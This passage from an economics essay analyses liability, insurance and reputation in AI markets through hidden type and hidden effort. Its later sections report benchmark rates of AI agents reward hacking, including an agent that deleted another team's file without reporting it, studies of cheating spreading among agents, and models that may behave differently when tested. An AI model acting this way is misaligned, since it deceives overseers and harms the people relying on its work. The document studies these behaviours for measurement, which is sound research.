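Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that liability gives a party too little reason to take care when it can't pay for the harm it might do. For example, a developer might have assets of 6,000 ($6 billion in the units of the running example) and a 2 in 1,000 chance each year that its model causes a disaster costing 100,000. Safety work costing 10 would halve that chance, saving society 100 a year on average. But the developer can't lose more than 6,000, so the work would save it only 6, which is less than the work costs, and it skips the work.

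Once compensation would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm might be. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about an AI system that kills a million people.

The article proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss. Since the developer can't pay more after a disaster, courts would have to award them for smaller accidents. If the same safety work also made an accident costing 100 less likely by one percentage point, a court could charge the developer 400 for each such accident. The developer would then save an average of 4 from the lower risk of small accidents and 6 from the lower risk of disaster, enough to cover the cost of the work. But this helps only if the work that prevents small accidents also prevents disasters.

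The developer's incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, care only lowers its chance of having to pay. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so doing the work frees it from liability. In the example, that saves it 0.002 × 6,000 = 12, so it does the work. Shavell found that a negligence rule can motivate parties with too few assets for strict liability to motivate them. But the court has to find out whether the developer did the work, so the negligence rule is weakest where even a lawsuit can't reveal effort.

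Leading developers can pay for ordinary accidents. Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement out of its own funds, so a failure costing a few hundred million dollars wouldn't bankrupt it. But a start-up hosting someone else's published weights could be judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, after a single serious failure.

Shavell also noted that such parties have little reason to buy liability insurance. Full cover for the disaster would cost the developer at least 100 a year even if it did the safety work, while its own expected loss is only 6, so most of the premium would go to protecting its victims. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see whether the developer did the work, it can charge 200 without it and 100 with it, and the developer will spend 10 to save 100. If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same either way, and the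 developer loses even the incentive of 6 that it had without insurance.

### What the insurer can't see

An insurer that covers developers has the same two problems as the developers' customers. Suppose that developers must pay customers 200 after each failure, that half of all models are sound and half are flawed, and that each developer knows which type it has. An insurer that can't tell sound models from flawed ones has to charge at least 12. The developer of a sound model expects to pay only 4 without insurance, so it won't buy unless it is very worried about a large bill. The insurer is left with flawed models and has to charge 20. A developer with full cover at a fixed premium can also save 10 by stopping its safety work, which raises the insurer's expected payout by 16.

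An insurer can respond by paying only part of each loss. If the developer bears the first 125 of each loss of 200, it still has reason to do the work, but the policy covers only 75. The insurer can also inspect its clients, charging 20 if it finds skipped work and 4 otherwise. Skipping the work saves the developer no money on average if the insurer detects it at least 62.5% of the time.

Most businesses that want AI insurance use models made by someone else. A hospital knows how its staff use a diagnostic assistant and how carefully they check its output, so it can have information and take actions that are hidden from its insurer. But it may know no more than the insurer about the model's disposition, and neither can price the risk from that without the developer's help.

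### Insurers withdraw

In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related losses from business policies. CSIS cites this report and adds that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for such exclusions. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation could be enough to remove cover. Insurers may not use the exclusions that regulators approve, though. AIG said it had no current plans to use the one it filed for, and most existing policies still cover AI-related losses because they were written without mentioning AI.

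Specialist insurers have started selling AI cover, but CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI has reportedly secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while facing claims worth billions.

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They find that insurers are sorting AI risks by type more than they are accepting or refusing AI as a whole. Some specialist policies cover false answers or declining accuracy, older policies leave it unclear whether many losses are covered, and new exclusions rule out others. The clearest new problem they identify is the failure of a model that many businesses use at once. Their comparison relies on what insurers say in public, so it doesn't show which claims insurers would pay.

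CSIS considers information the most fundamental problem. Insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist, so they can't deal with either adverse selection or moral hazard. One policy from the insurer AXA XL is consistent with this explanation, since it covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which the insurer can examine, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. That exclusion could also reflect a fear of correlated losses, because thousands of clients may use the same outside service. Even an insurer with perfect information would hesitate to insure them all against a fault in that service.

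The report's remedy is for governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this proposal, paid for the report. This funding is a reason to be cautious about the remedy, but it doesn't affect the reported exclusions and limits.

### Whether insurance would make AI safer

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. Trout argues that this is most likely where developers have too little reason to take care, for example because they could not pay the damages they would owe or because they are racing each other. He therefore expects insurers to do little to prevent small product failures, which customers and courts already punish, and more to prevent catastrophes that mainly harm third parties.

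Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that insurers should test AI systems directly and keep adjusting premiums as the technology changes. Developers should have to disclose incidents, and the law should make clear who pays for harm, preferably without victims having to prove fault. Otherwise insurers may find it cheaper to pay lawyers than to prevent accidents. He cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. By the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

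In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) base their doubts on the record of insurance against cyberattacks, which they argue did little to improve security over two decades. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data, and when ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers had to double or triple many premiums. They judged clients mainly by questionnaires and set premiums by revenue or industry, so a client that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing clients to less demanding rivals. The lawyers that insurers hired after an attack sometimes kept their findings out of writing, in case the findings came up in court.

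Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of this to happen again with AI, where experts agree even less about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to count.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, and now scan clients' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as a second login step. Even a crude premium that rises with the amount of AI a company deploys would discourage it from taking too much risk. He also thinks AI is easier to test than a nuclear plant, because an insurer can cheaply try to make a system misbehave. That is true of ordinary errors, but a model that detects a test may not show the disposition the insurer most needs to know about. Nuclear power is also easier to insure in other ways. America has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator,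 as CSIS points out, whereas businesses connect AI models to millions of processes and developers replace the models every few months.

Both sides want compulsory reporting of incidents, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. Together, their arguments also imply a difficulty for insurance, because insurers can measure risk best when failures are frequent and visible, but customers already give developers the most reason to avoid those failures.

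The most detailed plan comes from the insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per client by 2030 if insurers share incident data, standards and models of possible disasters. They would set premiums partly by test results, because AI changes too fast for past claims to be a good guide. Trout and three of his co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells such cover and requires certification to a standard called AIUC-1. Others work for insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of them would profit if the market grew, but they also know its practical difficulties well.

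Under their plan, insurers would for now exclude losses caused by the failure of an outside model provider, because over 80% of deployments depend on three providers and one fault could produce claims across many of them at once. This leaves a large gap for the customers in the running example, who could insure against their own mistakes in using a model but not against a flaw in the model.

For disasters, both Trout and the larger group suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers. CSIS favours a layered scheme like the one for American nuclear power, in which each operator covers a first layer of losses, the industry shares a second, and the government backs both. The larger group sketches an AI version with a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

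The earlier disaster example shows why sharing losses could help. Suppose five developers each cover the first 500 of any disaster they cause and share the next 20,000 equally. If one developer skips the safety work, it saves 10 but raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000. Its own expected losses rise by only 4.5, so it would skip the work if nobody checked. But the other four developers' expected losses rise by a total of 16, so they have good reason to send inspectors and make the work a condition of membership.

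A developer that insures itself through its own subsidiary gives nobody else such a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing this, and Trout would forbid it for catastrophic risks. Even the mutual would do too little safety work. Its members pay at most 20,500 of the 100,000 that the disaster costs, so they would reject work that costs 30 and saves society 100.

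## How data can tell hidden type from hidden effort

In the running example, a market can end up with only flawed models either because developers withdrew the sound ones or because nobody built sound ones. On any single day, a researcher would find the same prices and the same failures in both cases. To tell them apart, the researcher has to see how the market responds to a change, such as in what customers can find out or what developers gain by being careful.

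### Reputation for type and reputation for effort

In *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the theory, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) use the word "reputation" for two things. If a product's quality is fixed, its reputation is what buyers believe about that quality. Their example is the film *Gigli*, which both avoided because of what they heard from people who had seen it. If the seller chooses the quality each time, as a restaurant owner chooses between fresh ingredients and cheap ones, the seller's reputation is what buyers expect the seller to do. A trained model is like the finished film, and the company that will build the next model is more like the restaurant owner.

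When buyers are learning about a seller's fixed type, reputation gives the seller less and less reason to make an effort. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmstrom, 1999) studies managers whose ability nobody knows at first, including themselves. Results depend on ability, effort and chance, so a manager can look more able by working harder. Suppose employers' first impression counts for as much as one year's results. After one year, that year's results make up half of their estimate of the manager's ability. After ten years, the latest year's results make up only one-eleventh, so working harder that year does less to raise the estimate.

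The effect of a model's record similarly depends on what the customer already believed. After a serious failure, a customer who had thought the model equally likely to be sound or flawed will pay 5.3 less for it. A customer who had been 99% sure it was sound will pay only 0.6 less.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, reached a related result for sellers who know their own type. A seller can build a good reputation by imitating one that is always careful. But buyers keep seeing results that depend partly on the seller's conduct, and they eventually learn its type.

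Reputation that rewards effort need not fade, but keeping it must be profitable enough. Klein and Leffler (1981) argued that a seller keeps quality up only if its future sales are worth more than it would save by cheating now. Shapiro (1983) worked out the price this requires. Suppose customers find out at the end of each year whether a developer did the safety work, and never return to one that didn't. The developer's yearly profit must then be at least the interest on the 10 it could save by skipping the work. At an interest rate of 10%, that is 1 a year, so a sound model, which costs 88, has to sell for at least 89. A newcomer that nobody trusts may have to sell its first year's service for 78, the cost of a flawed model, and recover the loss of 10 from later profits.

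Customers of AI models usually find out much less than that. Let q be the chance that a developer keeps its customers for another year if it does the work, and q′ the chance if it doesn't. With an interest rate of r, the developer does the work if

yearly profit ≥ saving × (1 + r − q) / (q − q′)

| What customers go by | q | q′ | Profit needed per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety work itself | 100% | 0% | 1 |
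| The pooled records of a hundred customers | 98% | 6% | 1.3 |
| Only their own failures | 98% | 90% | 15 |

A sound model creates a gain of only 8 to share. That is too little for customers to make carefulness profitable if each relies on their own experience, but enough if they pool their records.

### When models last only a few months

Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* that Google released three of its Flash models in six weeks in 2026. A hundred customers learn little about a model in three weeks, because even a flawed one would have a 56% chance of going that long without a serious failure. Popular models have many more customers, so evidence would build up faster if someone collected it.

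A developer can still have reason to be careful when each of its models is sold only briefly. Suppose each model is on sale for three months, the safety work on it costs 2.5, and a hundred customers leave the developer for good if three or more of them have a serious failure in that time. Under this rule, customers leave after 46% of flawed models and about 1% of sound ones. A profit of about 0.9 a year per customer is then enough to make the safety work worthwhile. This works only if customers hold the old model's failures against the new one. If they judge each release afresh, a developer loses nothing by having neglected its last model, because that model is already off the market when they reach their verdict.

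Replacing models can even sustain the kind of reputation that depends on learning. In one version of Holmstrom's theory, the manager's ability keeps changing, so employers never finish learning about it. If the typical yearly change is as large as the typical effect of luck, the latest results always make up about 62% of the estimate. A developer that builds each model by modifying the last one is in a similar position. But if each new model's disposition had nothing to do with the last one's, customers could learn nothing about the new model from an old record.

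A developer can be known for things that outlast its models, such as admitting flaws promptly or holding back a model that fails its tests. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers to ask "reputation for what", which matters here because a reputation for capable models is no evidence of careful testing. Reputation also depends on the developer keeping the same identity. Cabral and Hortaçsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* finds that eBay sellers with worse records are more likely to leave, and may come back under a new identity. A reseller of AI models could do that in a day, but a company the size of OpenAI couldn't.

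### Whether riskier drivers buy more cover

Insurers supply much of the evidence on hidden types and hidden effort, because they record both what people buy and what happens to them afterwards. In *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (2000), Chiappori and Salanié tested whether French drivers with comprehensive cover had more accidents than drivers with only the compulsory minimum. Either hidden types or hidden effort would produce this pattern, since dangerous drivers have more reason to buy comprehensive cover and drivers who have it have less reason to be careful. Chiappori and Salanié found no such pattern among about 6,000 newly licensed drivers after allowing for what the insurer knew about each driver and car.

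A gap in accident rates would not have shown whether hidden type or hidden effort caused it. Suppose 10% of fully covered drivers have an accident each year, compared with 6% of those with minimum cover. Either problem could produce these figures. Moving everyone to minimum cover would leave both rates unchanged if the gap came from hidden type, but would lower the 10% rate to 6% if it came from hidden effort.

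Finding no gap isn't conclusive either. Cautious people may buy more insurance and drive more carefully, which could cancel out the effect of dangerous drivers buying more. New drivers may also not yet know how dangerous they are, much like a developer that doesn't know its model's type.

The equivalent test for AI would be whether models with a safety warranty fail less often. If they did, the reason might be that developers of sound models were more willing to offer a warranty, or that offering one made developers more careful. There is hardly anything to compare now because leading developers all refuse to give such warranties.

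### Changing the terms after people agree to them

Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated hidden type from hidden effort with an experiment in *Observing Unobservables*. A South African lender mailed loan offers to about 58,000 former customers, at interest rates the researchers chose at random. After people had agreed to borrow at the advertised rate, the lender unexpectedly gave some of them a lower one. Only then did it also tell some borrowers that they would get cheaper loans in future if they repaid on time.

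Some borrowers had accepted different advertised rates but ended up paying the same rate. Their terms were identical, so any difference in repayment arose because the advertisements had attracted different people. Borrowers who had accepted the same advertised rate but paid different rates were alike on average, so differences in their repayment came from the terms. Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of hidden information. They roughly estimated that moral hazard caused 13% to 21% of defaults.

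A higher interest rate also makes a loan harder to repay, so borrowers charged more may have defaulted because they ran out of money. Borrowers' response to the promise of cheaper future loans is better evidence of effort, because the promise didn't change the cost of the current loan. All the borrowers were former customers whose records the lender already had, so hidden types may matter more among new customers.

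A large buyer of AI services could run a similar experiment on hosts. It would offer some hosts a fixed fee and others a contract with penalties for serving a cheaper model. After hosts had signed, but before they started work, it would tell some of those with penalties that it had waived them, and it would secretly test every host. Suppose it got these results:

| Contract advertised | Contract applied | Requests that went to a cheaper model |
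|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | Fixed fee | 30% |
| Penalties | Penalties waived | 26% |
| Penalties | Penalties | 8% |

Among hosts that signed the same contract, the penalties reduce substitution by 18 percentage points, which is an effect on effort. The other 4 points come from the kind of host each contract attracts. Those points may also be related to effort, because a host that plans to cheat will avoid a contract with penalties. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2016) cites a study of American health insurance in which some employees chose their cover partly by how they expected to behave once they had it.

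There are probably enough resellers for an experiment like this, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Chance differences between so few companies would outweigh most effects. The surprise would also work only once or twice before hosts came to expect it.

### eBay sellers who improved instead of leaving

Klein and colleagues used a change that eBay made for its own reasons in May 2008, when it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Until then, many buyers had kept quiet about bad sellers for fear of a bad rating in return. eBay said when it announced the change that sellers retaliated eight times as often as buyers did. The new rule let buyers complain safely, which made bad sellers easier to recognise.

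To see how sellers reacted, the researchers needed a measure of sellers' conduct that the change didn't affect. Since May 2007, buyers had also been able to give sellers star ratings for the accuracy of the description, communication, and the speed and price of shipping. eBay published only the averages, which hid who had given which rating, and it did not change this system in 2008. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 users in five categories, such as laptops and trading cards, from July 2006 to July 2009.

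If the change had worked mainly by reducing adverse selection, bad sellers would have left faster, whereas a reduction in moral hazard would have raised the ratings of the sellers who stayed. Those ratings rose significantly, but the rate of leaving did not. The 2013 version of *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* adds that ratings rose especially for sellers who had done badly before. It explains that these sellers stayed because leaving would have been worse for them than behaving better.

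Sellers still differed in type, since those with the worst ratings before the change improved but generally remained below the others. Buyers may also have moved their business to better sellers without driving the worse ones out, which wouldn't show up in a count of departures. Because the study followed people already on the site, it couldn't show whether better sellers joined.

A decline in quality just before a seller leaves can also point to hidden effort. According to Klein and colleagues, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers get more negative feedback just before they leave the site than over their whole time there. A seller with no future sales to protect may stop trying, though a run of bad luck could also bring complaints and drive the seller out. The same comparison would be more informative for AI because a model's weights don't degrade on their own. If the service gets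 worse in the last weeks before a model is retired, either the host has changed something or customers are using it differently.

### A test for AI markets

Researchers could look for similar evidence about AI when an independent tester starts publishing a new safety measure. If customers then switch to safer models that were already on sale, they had been unable to tell which models were safer, which is the problem of hidden type. Publication can't change the weights of existing models, but it can change how developers build the next ones. If later models are safer because of it, developers had been leaving out safety work they could have done, which is the problem of hidden effort.

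Suppose two developers each have half the market. One's model has a 2% yearly chance of serious failure, and the other's has a 10% chance, so the average customer faces a 6% chance. A year after a tester publishes these figures, the safer developer has 70% of the market, and its rival has released a new model with a 6% chance. The average customer's chance is now 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% = 3.2%.

If customers had moved but no model had improved, the average would have fallen to 4.4%. This attributes 1.6 points of the total fall to customers moving and 1.2 to effort. Counting the model's improvement first attributes 2 points to effort and 0.8 to customers moving. The data can't show which order is right, so a report should give both estimates.

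Customers may also stay because developers improve before anyone leaves. The eBay sellers seem to have reacted this way, so their customers' staying isn't evidence that those customers had nothing to learn.

It is harder to show that publication caused the improvement, because developers might have built safer models anyway as their methods got better. A tester could test this by measuring many kinds of bad behaviour and choosing at random which results to publish. If models improved faster on the published kinds than on the unpublished ones, publication was probably the reason. Developers might still have trained their models to pass the published tests without making them safer, so researchers would also need to know how often the models failed in real use.

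### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The security start-up Gray Swan created an opportunity to try this on 1 December 2026, when it launched a public record of its safety tests. One of the record's measures is reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to satisfy whoever or whatever checks the result. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

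The table gives some cheating rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
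| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The likely range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be partly luck. An error of that size couldn't explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some reason not to offend them.

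If a company's carefulness were fixed and determined how its models behave, two Google models should not differ this much. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September (Doshi and Popa 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*), and Gray Swan's report on Gemini 4 Neon is dated 18 November, only eleven weeks later. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

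Still, a customer can learn something from the developer's name. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is some evidence of a lasting difference between companies.

The gap between the two Google models doesn't measure effort. Google may have done more safety work on Neon, but Flash is also a cheaper model for everyday tasks, and its training may have differed in ways unrelated to safety. Flash came out three weeks after its predecessor, which could mean that Google hurried the testing or that it was developing several models at once. The same doubts apply to Anthropic's fall from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan published the rates after all these models had been built, so publication can't have caused any of the differences. The rates are a baseline for the test proposed above, which begins with the next models.

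How often a model cheats also depends on its working conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

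Two customers of the same model could therefore see very different rates of cheating even if the model's type and the developer's effort are the same. If businesses start using agents in large teams, recorded failures may rise even as models improve. And because cheating spreads, a hundred failures in one customer's network may be closer to one independent observation than to a hundred.

Figures from Britain's AI Security Institute, which also measures cheating, would help to check the results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. The automated monitor that reviews each model's actions misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures as minimums. Researchers can't combine these figures with Gray Swan's, because the tests and definitions differ, but they could see whether both sets fall for the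 same developers.

### New state laws as natural experiments

Frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027 and will require developers to disclose more about safety and incidents. Like eBay's change in 2008, they change what outsiders can find out, starting on a known date.

Researchers need a measure that a change in the rules doesn't directly affect, like eBay's star ratings. Counts of the incidents that developers report aren't enough, because they will rise when reporting becomes compulsory, even if models are no more dangerous than before. Gray Swan's scores could work if it keeps the test the same before and after January.

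Researchers will have difficulty finding a comparison group for the regulated companies. Developers sell the same models in every state, so any changes New York's law causes also reach customers in Texas. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below the law's revenue threshold, but there are very few of them. California already had a similar law, and developers had months to prepare for the new ones, so some of the effect may have come early. The Illinois law could be more useful later because its audits start a year after it takes effect, so researchers may be able to separate the effect of disclosure from the added effect of monitoring.

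The most useful data are not public. To measure how customers switch between models, researchers would need each model's monthly share of use, which only the hosts know. To measure effort directly, they would need auditors or embedded evaluators to tell them how much a developer spent on safety before each release and which tests it skipped. They would also need records of failures in use that include how the customer had set up the model.

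Old models have to remain available too. A tester that improves its methods can compare new models with old ones only by running both through the new test, and the developer may have withdrawn the old ones by then. Developers could solve this cheaply by letting testers keep using retired versions.
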